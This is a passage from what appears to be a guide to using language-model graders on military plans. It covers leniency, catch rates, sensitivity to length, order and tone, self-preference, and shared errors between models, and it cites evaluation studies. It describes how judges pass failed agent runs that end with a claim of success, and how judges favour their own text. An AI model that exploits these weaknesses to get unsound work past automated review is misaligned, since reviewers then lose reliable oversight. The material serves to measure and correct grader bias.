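A grader can rank plans much as officers do but still score them too high or too low, which matters once a staff sets a pass mark. It is *lenient* if it gives higher scores or passes more plans than qualified people do, and *severe* if it does the opposite.

### Two kinds of leniency

Leniency can be measured as the grader's average score minus the officers' average on the same plans, or as the share of unsound plans that the grader passes. A grader can be lenient by one measure and not by the other.

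In an invented example, officers score 100 plans with a pass mark of 60. They give each of the 80 sound plans 80 points and each of the 20 unsound ones 40, for an average of 72. One model scores every plan ten points higher than the officers do. Its average is 82, but it fails every unsound plan, because those get 50. Another model gives every plan 72. Its average matches the officers', but it passes all 20 unsound plans. Subtracting ten points corrects the first model's scores, but no adjustment can correct the second model's, because they don't distinguish sound plans from unsound ones.

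Most graders are less extreme. Suppose a grader passes 95 percent of the sound plans and catches 30 percent of the unsound ones:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Unsound plans | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Of 100 plans, 20 of them unsound, the grader approves 76 of the sound plans and rejects 6 of the unsound ones, so it judges 82 correctly. A grader that approved every plan would judge 80 correctly. The commander receives 90 approved plans, of which 14 are unsound, so the review has reduced the share of unsound plans only from 20 percent to about 16 percent.

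A staff should therefore ask for both the *acceptance rate*, which is the share of sound plans the grader accepts (here 95 percent), and the *catch rate*, which is the share of unsound plans it catches (here 30 percent).

### Graders that accept too readily

Some real graders have done no better than the invented one. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge comments that models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had marked each comment from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid, so a judge could approve nearly everything and still look accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5 percent, but also accepted the fewest valid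 ones, 83.8 percent. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges.

Those models are now old, and the best newer ones do much better on ordinary cases. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,019 records of software agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. People decided whether each agent had succeeded, and 27 models then judged the same records. A harder subset of 284 records consists mostly of those on which the human annotators initially disagreed. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

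| Judge | Acceptance rate, all records | Catch rate, all records | Acceptance rate, hard subset | Catch rate, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |

Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. But GPT-5 was severe on the hard subset, where it accepted fewer than half of the successful runs. A headquarters that tests a grader only on easy plans could misjudge whether the grader is too lenient or too severe.

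The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of what it had done. When Sun and colleagues removed that text and kept the screenshots, 22.7 percent of the verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 7 percent when they altered the screenshots. A failed run that ended with a claim of success was therefore especially likely to pass. Models that draft plans often end them with a similar claim, such as "This course of action meets all of the commander's criteria." A staff can delete such lines before grading but should leave in the description of what units will do, because the judges were less accurate without the agent's text.

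The same leniency appears in other fields. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 percent of the errors by the three best small judges came from accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that check answers, cites a test on mathematics in which a language model accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of the right ones. It also cites an exception, a specialised model that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones.

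Leniency can also be measured by comparing a model's average score with that of human experts. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of how models assess the risk posed by merchants, five models scored 0.46 points higher on average than the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five models with a human expert on 302 answers and found four of the models lenient. One of the four, Grok 4.3, had only a small average gap, because it scored some answers far too high and others far too low. Since an average can hide such errors, the staff should also look at the typical size of the gap on a single plan.

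### Graders that are stricter than people

In a study of air traffic control, a language model graded more severely than a human expert. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) had nine models play the controller on a recorded flight over San Francisco Bay. GPT-5.5 scored their radio messages from 1 to 5, with the real controller's replies for comparison. A human expert then scored 180 of the messages, and gave them 0.79 points more on average than GPT-5.5 did (3.91 against 3.12).

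| Model's score | Messages in the sample | How much higher the expert scored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 90 | 0.40 |
| About 3 | 45 | 0.91 |
| 1 or 2 | 45 | 1.44 |

The gap grew as quality fell, which Ghazanfari and colleagues take as a sign that the model grades bad work harshly. Part of this pattern could be *regression to the mean*, an artefact of sorting the messages by the model's own scores. The bottom group will include some messages that the model happened to mark too low, and almost any other grader would score those higher.

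This effect can't explain the whole gap, though. In the top group, it should have made the expert's scores lower than the model's, but they were 0.40 points higher.

The expert saw the model's scores while grading, which probably pulled the two sets of scores together. The true gap may therefore be larger, and the reported kappa of 0.60 is probably too high. The expert also worked alone and may have been generous. Because neither the expert nor the model gave pass/fail verdicts, the study does not measure a catch rate.

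*SecRespond* (2026) offers cleaner evidence. A security expert and the models graded responses to computer break-ins using the same detailed rubric, and the expert did not see the models' scores. The models were again slightly stricter, but their scores differed from the expert's by only 0.15 points on average.

Essay grading shows how much severity depends on the choice of model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school examination on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Eleven were stricter than the human graders. Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 below, although the two models ranked the essays about equally well. That 219-point gap would be 22 points on a 100-point plan rubric. Pairs of trained people who graded a separate set of English essays differed by only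 about 1 percent of the scale.

Sunkavalli also shows that grouping essays by the human score can mislead. When he grouped the Brazilian essays this way, the models seemed to score weak essays 62 points too high and strong ones 216 points too low. He then checked the English essays by grouping them by one person's score and comparing the models' scores with a second person's. The pattern held in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. A staff that wants to know whether its grader is softer on bad plans should run the same check, with two officers scoring each plan.

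Nobody has published a measurement of leniency on military plans, and SALUTE's averages suggested leniency on some criteria and severity on others. A headquarters therefore has to measure whether its own model is lenient or severe with its rubric and type of plan.

### Length, tone, format and order

A grader can also respond to features unrelated to whether a plan would work. The best recent measurements come from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, in which Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave pairs of answers to two models from 2024 and five from 2026. The researchers changed one feature at a time and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when they repeated the same question. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. They rewrote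 the worse answer to make it more attractive and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong.

**Order.** Staffs number their courses of action, so a grader may always read Course of Action 1 first. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the two answers changed 37 percent of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 percent for GPT-4o, but at most 6 percent for the 2026 models. Order can still affect smaller models strongly. When Zhou and colleagues put the worse answer first, Qwen3-8B changed 45.8 percent of its correct verdicts. A headquarters that has to run a small model on a classified network may therefore still have this problem.

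**Length.** A drafting model can easily turn a 10-page plan into 30 pages that repeat the same content. Older graders rewarded such padding. o4-mini switched to a longer wrong answer in 30.5 percent of the cases it had first judged correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 11.2 percent. The 2026 models penalize padding instead. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 changed. Padding is a fault in a military order, but a grader that penalizes length might also mark down a plan for annexes that the units need.

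**Format and polish.** An operations order has a standard layout of five paragraphs, from the situation to command and signals. A plan can have every heading in place and say nothing useful under "Sustainment". More attractive formatting on the worse answer overturned between 13.7 and 22.1 percent of the correct verdicts by the three older models. (Some of these changes were probably ordinary inconsistency. Over all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times.)

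**Tone.** If the intelligence is uncertain, the correct wording is "We assess with moderate confidence that the reserve will not move before dawn", even though "The enemy reserve will not move before dawn" sounds better. An assertive tone overturned 5.9 to 11.6 percent of the three older models' correct verdicts. Added detail, such as figures with extra decimal places, overturned 1.7 to 10.0 percent. Planners scored by a grader with these biases would learn to hide their doubts.

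Emotional language had a much larger effect on the 2026 models, changing 29 to 38 verdicts per 100, mostly against the emotional answer. Rewriting the answers to add emotion may also have made them less clear. This effect matters less for military plans, which rarely have an angry or cheerful tone. Adding invented citations to the better answer changed 26 to 35 verdicts per 100, again mostly against that answer. The models may have been right to distrust these citations, since some were implausible. But nobody has tested whether a plan with many genuine references to field manuals would lose marks too, as it might.

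### Correcting the scores

Telling the grader to be fair is not enough to prevent bias. Lukassen and colleagues told every model to ignore the order and length of the answers, but padding still changed verdicts.

A staff can add plans with known serious faults to each batch and count how many the grader fails. This gives a catch rate without anyone re-grading the whole batch. The staff must list these plans and remove them afterwards so that none reaches the commander.

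The two rates can also correct the overall count. If the grader passes a share *q* of all plans, and *a* and *b* are its pass rates for sound and unsound plans, the true share of sound plans is (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). The invented grader passes 90 percent of plans, but the formula gives the correct share, (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.80. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version with all 14 judges and human labels for five models' comments. It estimated the share of valid comments to within 1.2 percentage points for a model whose labels it had not used. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points.

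The correction needs many known bad plans. If the grader catches 3 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 11 to 60 percent. If it catches 30 out of 100, the interval narrows to 22 to 40 percent, and the estimated share of sound plans still ranges from 71 to 86 percent. A staff can reach 100 by adding a few known bad plans to each batch over several months, as long as the grader stays the same. The correction estimates how many plans are unsound but doesn't identify them.

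Comparing each pair of plans in both orders guards against a preference for whichever comes first. Lukassen and colleagues tested a version of this on eight cheap models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. All eight favoured one position. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes that preference, because each answer appears once in each position. Using both orders doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

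The staff can tell the grader to look for reasons to fail a plan and to pass it only if it finds none. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), models judged answers to questions about images, and persuasive explanations led them to accept wrong answers. Telling the models to decide conservatively increased their rejections of wrong answers by 25 percent, and having them answer the question first increased rejections by 13 percent. The effects varied by model. If the invented grader rejected a quarter more unsound plans, it would stop seven or eight instead of six, and a dozen would still pass.

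A grader told to find faults may also invent them. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) calls this a "paranoia tax", in which the judge rejects short but valid reasoning, and advises using few rules for criticism. Suppose the instruction to find faults doubles the invented grader's catches to 12 but makes it reject 16 sound plans instead of 4. Its accuracy drops to 76 percent, worse than the rubber stamp. Yet only 8 of the 72 plans it passes are unsound, and officers can recover the 16 sound plans by reading the 28 it rejected. The trade is sensible only if they have time to do so.

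Asking a model judge about results may work better than asking it to be suspicious. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models judged explanations of why somebody's request had been denied. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. When one explanation would help the person get approval and another would not, their ratings favoured the helpful one only 56 to 62 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, one judge favoured the helpful explanation 96 percent of the time.

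For the river crossing, the staff could replace "Is the reasoning sound?" with "If the brigade does exactly what this plan states, will the last tank be across before dawn?" The researchers could check the outcomes of the denied requests exactly, so the gain may be smaller for questions about what the enemy will do.

When several models grade a plan, the staff can use a minority veto, which fails the plan if only a few of them object. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a simple majority vote of 14 judges caught 19.2 percent of the invalid comments. When four objections were enough to reject a comment, the judges caught 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid ones. This only brings the panel up to the level of the invented grader.

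**Recalibration against human scores.** If a model is consistently too harsh or too generous, officers can score a sample of plans and the staff can subtract the average gap from the model's scores. When Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays, the models' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with only ten human-scored essays, and to 160 with a hundred. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting an average cannot remove. Averaging repeated runs of the same model doesn't remove it either, and only makes a biased score more stable.

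Recalibration can also replace one kind of error with a worse one. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays and wrongly passed 1 percent. After recalibration with a hundred essays, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. That is a clear improvement for a school, but a commander who thinks approving an unsound plan is worse than rejecting a sound one might want a higher pass mark after recalibration.

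The adjustment is valid for only one version of the model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points, so a staff that updated its grader could think its planners had got worse. Sunkavalli estimates that re-scoring the same 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes he studied at least 86 percent of the time, and that detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. A headquarters can keep a fixed set of plans and re-score them after every update, before grading any new plans.

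## Whether models favour plans they wrote themselves

When Gemini graded its own oral examination at the Army War College, it gave itself higher marks than the faculty did. Leniency could explain this, if Gemini would have graded anyone as generously. *Self-preference* is a narrower error, in which a grader scores its own text higher than other text that independent raters find equally good. If a staff uses a model to compare its own plans with those of officers or other models, subtracting a fixed number of points from every score corrects for leniency but leaves the model's plans with an unfair advantage.

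The published measurements below come from everyday questions, computer code, medicine and cyber defence, not from military plans.

### Separating favour from merit

A model that ranks its own plans first may simply write better plans. To find out, the staff needs scores from somebody else. In an invented example, a model and several officers grade the same plans, some of which the model wrote:

| | Plans the model wrote | Plans by other authors | Gap |
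|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average score | 84 | 74 | 10 |
| Officers' average score | 76 | 70 | 6 |

The officers also think that the model's plans are better, by 6 points. Self-preference is what remains of the model's gap after subtracting theirs:

If a model scores its own plans 10 points higher than others' plans, and officers score the model's plans 6 points higher than those same plans by others, the model favours its own plans by 4 points more than the officers do.

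Simpler comparisons overstate the favouritism. The 10-point gap between the model's scores for its own plans and for other plans partly reflects real differences in merit. The model also scores its own plans 8 points higher than the officers do (84 against 76), but it scores everyone else's plans 4 points higher too, so half of that difference is leniency.

A model can also favour its own plans without scoring them higher than others. Suppose the officers score the model's plans at 66, 4 points below the other group, and the model gives both groups 74. Relative to the officers' scores, the model has favoured its own plans by 4 points.

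The subtraction assumes that one point represents the same difference in quality for both graders. If the model spreads its scores more widely, so that 1 point from the officers corresponds to 1.5 from the model, a deserved gap of 6 points becomes 9 on the model's scale, leaving only 1 point of self-preference. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a single regression that estimates each grader's general leniency, how sensitive it is to quality, how much it favours its own text, and how much it favours text from its developer's other models.

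In one study, nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all 5,364 answers, which three trained people also rated. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *UDA* (2025) found a similar spread on another set of questions, with some models over-rating their own answers relative to other graders and some under-rating them. A headquarters therefore can't assume the direction or size of the error.

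### Why a model might prefer its own text

The first proposed cause is that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models pairs of news summaries and asked which one they had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary in 59.5 percent of cases and preferred it in 87.7 percent. The researchers also trained models to recognise their own writing. In one run, a model trained on 500 examples recognised its own summaries 65 percent of the time and preferred them equally often. When the model was trained on text length instead, the figures were 8 and 13 percent.

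Wataoka and colleagues proposed a different cause the same year. They suggested that a model may favour text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and *perplexity* measures how poorly those probabilities predict a text. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. This could also explain why a model favours text from the same developer's other models, if similar training makes their writing predictable to one another.

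Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations, recognition and predictability, on nine models that graded computer code. They divided the rate at which a grader wrongly passed its own failed code by the rate at which it wrongly passed failed code from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.88 for code that the grader recognised as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it did not recognise. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, the ratio was still 1.48, so predictability can't be the whole explanation. Recognition fits these results better, although the code that a grader recognises may also differ in other ways.

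### How much of the preference is deserved?

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that, on tasks with checkable answers, stronger models chose their own answers more often mainly because those answers were better. But when the stronger models were wrong, they also preferred their own answers more often. So if a staff uses its best model to both draft and grade plans, the model's preference for its own plan is usually right, but is least reliable when the plan is bad.

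A model that wrongly prefers its own answer may be showing poor judgement rather than favouritism. If it failed a mathematics problem, it may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. For example, if a grader prefers its own wrong answer to a right one 45 percent of the time, and prefers another model's wrong answer 40 percent of the time, only the 5-point difference is self-preference and the other 40 points are poor judgement.

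Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference survived this control. The 2024 result on news summaries did especially badly. On one set of articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 49.2 percent of its vote, but it gave other models' inferior summaries nearly 18 points more. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its judgement.)

Some models kept a substantial bias. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B's figure fell from 65.4 to 23.3 percent. Larger models generally kept more of the bias than smaller ones. Asking the grader to reason step by step before voting did not reliably help.

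Roytburg and colleagues mostly used models from 2024 or earlier. Pombal and colleagues tested newer ones, and had them judge separate yes-or-no items instead of picking a winner. The items came from three sources: simple writing instructions such as "no commas", hidden tests that a computer program must pass, and doctors' criteria for medical advice. The correct verdicts came from software for the first two and from a majority vote of five models for the third. The table shows the same ratio as before for five of the twelve graders.

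| Grader | Writing instructions | Code tests | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on the code tests is a ratio of rare errors, since 97 percent of its verdicts were correct. The ratio is also partly due to a strong programmer's mistakes being subtle. Among programs about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and zero in the easiest. On medical items that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer, a difference that merit can't explain.

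GPT-5 scored its own medical answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict. The bias also extended to related models. On the code tests, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass failed work by GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, as failed work by unrelated models. The ratio was 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its smaller relative, Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Why SecRespond's graders showed little favour

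*SecRespond*, the test of responses to computer break-ins, found by contrast that no grader gave noticeably higher scores to its own family. The graders, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also among the 23 models tested. The researchers compared each grader's scores with the average of all three. The GPT grader was the strictest with every model.

The rubric probably helped, because it left graders little room to favour a related model's report. The researchers had carried out the break-ins themselves, so they knew what a good report should find, and security experts turned this into 280 checkpoints. For each one, the grader awarded a point if the report identified the problem, another if it cited specific evidence such as a file path, and a third if it named the right cause. Graders had to quote the report and give no credit for things that the agent had "probably checked".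 An invented finding reduced the score to zero.

Yes-or-no items can't be the whole reason, because the code tests had those too, and GPT-5's self-preference there was very large. In *SecRespond*, the grader looks for a known fact in a report, whereas a code grader has to work out what a program does to decide whether it will pass a hidden test. A model that made a mistake while writing the program may repeat it while grading. The results for writing instructions support this explanation, since a grader can check for commas by looking, and most ratios there were close to 1.

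The test may also understate the effect, because each grader's own score is part of the average it is compared with. If one of three graders adds 0.3 points for its own family and the others add nothing, the average rises by 0.1, and the grader appears only 0.2 points too generous. The researchers also published only one figure for all checkpoints, which covered both finding the damage and planning the repair. Judging whether a repair plan is complete takes more discretion and is closer to judging a military plan, and favouritism there could exist without showing in the overall figure.

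### Graders that were also contestants in WARBENCH

WARBENCH, the test of tactical decisions in past conflicts, also had models grade their own decisions. Its three graders, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were among the nine models tested, so each supplied a third of its own score for decision quality.

Li and colleagues did not measure self-preference. They acknowledge that model graders can be biased, and they rely on the rubric and the panel of three to limit this. They report that pairs of graders agreed 87 percent of the time on a sample of 27 scenarios. But they don't say who wrote the answers the graders disagreed on, or publish each grader's scores separately.

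The published results allow a rough estimate of how much favour would matter. Out of ten, GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 7.9 for decision quality, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not a grader, averaged 7.7. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 7.1, and Qwen3.5-397B, another non-grader, averaged 6.9. Because each grader's marks make up a third of the score, GPT-5.4 Pro would have needed to give itself an undeserved 0.6 points to create its lead over Gemini, and DeepSeek would have needed about 0.7 to create its lead over Qwen. GPT-5's bonus on medical answers was equivalent to about 0.5 points. Favour of that size would account for most of GPT-5.4 Pro's lead without reversing the order, so those two close rankings are uncertain. It could not explain the much larger gap between these models and the small ones, which scored around 2.

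The graders' effect on the legal scores should be smaller. Those scores used a majority vote, so a grader's vote for its own answer could change the result only when the other two graders disagreed with each other.

The researchers could test for self-preference without new grading, because the three graders scored every answer separately. In an invented example, Claude gives its own answers 8.8 and the other two graders give them 8.3, a difference of 0.5. On answers by Gemini and the large Qwen and Llama models, Claude gives 7.3 and the other two give 7.2, a difference of 0.1. Claude's self-preference is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points. The contestants should be of similar strength, because a grader may treat very bad answers differently.

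That calculation still uses two models as the standard, and they might score Claude's answers too low. Officers would need to score a sample of the same answers, without knowing who wrote them, to show which grader was more accurate.

### Remedies and their limits

A staff should remove model names, file details and phrases such as "as I proposed earlier" before a model grades the plans. This takes little effort, but the model may still recognise its own style. The effect of names is also hard to predict. *UDA*, drawing on earlier work, reports that large models favour their own answers less when they see the real names, while small models favour them more. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as the grader's own or as someone else's can bias the verdict in both directions. Telling the grader that a rival wrote every plan is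 therefore not a safe way to correct for this favouritism.

The graders in *SecRespond* may have seen the models' names. Its scoring form has a field for the name of the model under test, and the researchers don't say whether they hid the names from the graders. If the graders did see them, the small effect the researchers found might not carry over to anonymous plans.

**Rewriting every plan in one format** removes some of the clues to who wrote it that remain when names are hidden. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies writing style as one of two factors that influence self-preference and can help to reduce it. The other is the data used in the later stages of a model's training, which a headquarters normally can't change.

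Rewriting can also alter the plan. In the invented river crossing, a model asked to tidy the text might add the missing second crossing site, and the draft would get credit for something its author forgot. It could also change "if the river stays low" into a plain statement that the river is low. It is safer to give all authors the same template before they start, with tables for times, units and fuel, and to let ordinary software standardise the layout. Even then, the grader may prefer the northern crossing because it would have chosen the same site, and no change of wording removes that preference.

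**Using a grader from another developer** is the most direct remedy, because the grader then wrote none of the plans it compares. A different model from the same developer is a poor substitute, as GPT-5's treatment of GPT-oss-120B shows. Models from different developers can still be related through their training data. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research in which graders favoured models trained on the graders' own output, so a staff should ask the vendor what data the drafting model was trained on. An outside grader can also make the same mistakes as the drafting model, even if it doesn't favour that model.

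When several models both write and grade plans, barring each from grading its own creates a new bias if some graders are stricter than others. In *SecRespond*, the GPT grader was the harshest, so excluding it from grading GPT's own reports would have raised their average score. Before excluding any grader, the staff should adjust the graders' scores to have the same average on a common set of plans that none of them wrote.

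A panel that excludes none of its members reduces self-preference but does not remove it. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single graders with a majority vote of five models from different developers, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On the writing instructions, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

**Replacing overall judgement with checklist items.** In the same study, graders showed much more self-preference when choosing between two texts than when judging checklist items or scoring a single text. This is a reason not to let a model make the final choice between its own plan and an officer's. Checklist items were no better than single scores at limiting self-preference, and judging them one at a time produced slightly more of it than judging them all together. A staff that asks about supply and timing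 in separate runs, to keep one score from affecting another, may therefore slightly increase self-preference.

On the medical test, self-preference was stronger for items that described a fault. A military equivalent would be "the plan treats the river level as certain". Self-preference was also stronger for items about communication than for items about accuracy. Removing items on which graders often disagreed reduced it, but on a military rubric those could be the important ones, so an officer should grade them. Giving the grader more time to reason did not help. GPT-5's ratio on the writing instructions was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high, a difference well within the margin of error.

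### A headquarters with one approved model

On a classified network, the model that drafted a plan may be the only grader available. How much its preference for its own plans matters then depends on what the staff is comparing.

If the grading model also wrote all forty plans for the river crossing, any favour towards its own work should raise their scores by roughly the same amount and leave their order mostly intact. The staff can still use the ranking to decide which five to read first. Using a pass mark is riskier because the raised scores let weak plans through, but the staff can correct for this as it would for leniency.

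A model's bias towards its own plans is a serious problem when it grades one against a plan by the staff's own officers. The bias then helps only the model's plan, and if the officers' plan loses, they may not find out why. The model can still list the faults in both plans, and software can check their fuel and timing, but an officer who wrote neither should choose between them.

The staff can measure how much a model favours its own plans by planting the same kinds of fault in sound plans by officers and by the model, then having the model grade them all with names removed. Suppose the model misses 8 of 20 faults in the officers' plans and 12 of 20 in its own. It has missed 1.5 times as many in its own plans, but with so few plans the difference could easily be chance. The same proportions in 100 plans of each kind would be hard to attribute to chance.

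If a model scores its own plans higher than officers' plans, it may be giving higher scores to machine-written prose in general. To check this, the staff also needs plans written by a second model. The second model does not need approval for the classified network if the staff runs the test on an ordinary computer, with an invented crisis and unclassified data. This works only if the same version of the approved model is also available outside the network.

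## When the drafting model and the checking model make the same mistakes

Using a grader from another developer avoids the problem of a model favouring its own plan, but the grader can still make the same mistakes as the drafting model. If both models put a bridge's load limit at 70 tonnes when it is 60, the review will miss the error. *Error correlation* is the degree to which two models go wrong on the same points more often than they would by chance. When it is high, a second check is much less useful. Nobody has published a measurement of it on military plans, so the figures below come from examination questions, forecasts, computer code and similar material.

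### What a second check catches

Suppose the invented river-crossing plan depends on 100 separate points, such as the load a bridge can carry. The drafting model gets a share *p* of them wrong, and a checking model that works through the same points gets a share *q* wrong. The chance that both go wrong on a point is

pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

The first term, *pq*, is the share of points on which both models would err by chance alone. φ (phi) is the correlation between their errors, and it is 0 when the errors are unrelated. If the drafter errs on 10 percent of points and the checker on 20 percent, *pq* is 2 percent and the square root is 12 percent. In every 100 points, 2 faults then slip through if the errors are independent, and 8 if φ is 0.5 (2 + 0.5 × 12).

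| Of 100 points | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter wrong, checker catches it | 8 | 2 |
| Drafter wrong, checker misses it | 2 | 8 |
| Drafter right, checker objects anyway | 18 | 12 |
| Both right | 72 | 78 |

The checker is right on 80 points in both columns, so testing it without the drafter would not reveal the difference. When its errors are correlated with the drafter's, it catches two of the drafter's ten faults instead of eight. A busy staff might well prefer the checker with correlated errors, because it also raises fewer false alarms.

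A weaker checker can therefore be the better second check. A checker that errs on 30 percent of points, with φ at 0.1, misses 4.4 faults, while one that errs on 10 percent, with φ at 0.5, misses 5.5. However, the weaker checker wrongly objects to about 26 sound points, compared with 4 or 5 for the stronger one.

The formula counts two models as failing together even if they give different wrong answers, but the most dangerous case is when both give the same wrong answer. If the drafter puts the bridge's limit at 70 tonnes and the checker puts it at 50, the staff will see the disagreement and look up the limit.

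### How many graders a panel is worth

A similar formula applies to panels. If *n* graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho) between pairs, the panel holds about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Four graders, the number on Epstein's wargame panel, would be worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 at a correlation of 0.5. The formula comes from survey research, where ten people from one village tell a pollster less than ten people from all over the country. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so no number of graders with a correlation of 0.5 is worth more than two.

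This figure describes how much information the votes hold. It does not predict how often the majority will be right, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived a limit on accuracy itself. If every model has an error rate ε, and their underlying tendencies to err correlate at ρ, the error rate of the combined verdict cannot fall below

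Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε at 20 percent and ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of models, combined in the best possible way, would be wrong on about 12 percent of questions.

Shared errors also make comparisons look more certain than they are. If ten graders each compare the same 100 pairs of plans, the staff has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs, so it should count each pair as one observation. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that treated each pair as one observation did not.

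### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, conducted the largest survey of mistakes that models share. They used the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and that 349 models gave to 12,032 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched.

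When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33 percent. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models.

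Two models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, but their accuracy mattered more. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points. According to the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions both missed. If both were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, that figure would be about 74 percent. Models from different companies can still make almost all the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time when both erred, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

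The researchers then had the best model from each company mark the others' answers. These judges marked weaker models too high because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also marked stronger models too low, since a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the right answer. A headquarters that uses an older model to check a newer one can expect it to reject some correct answers.

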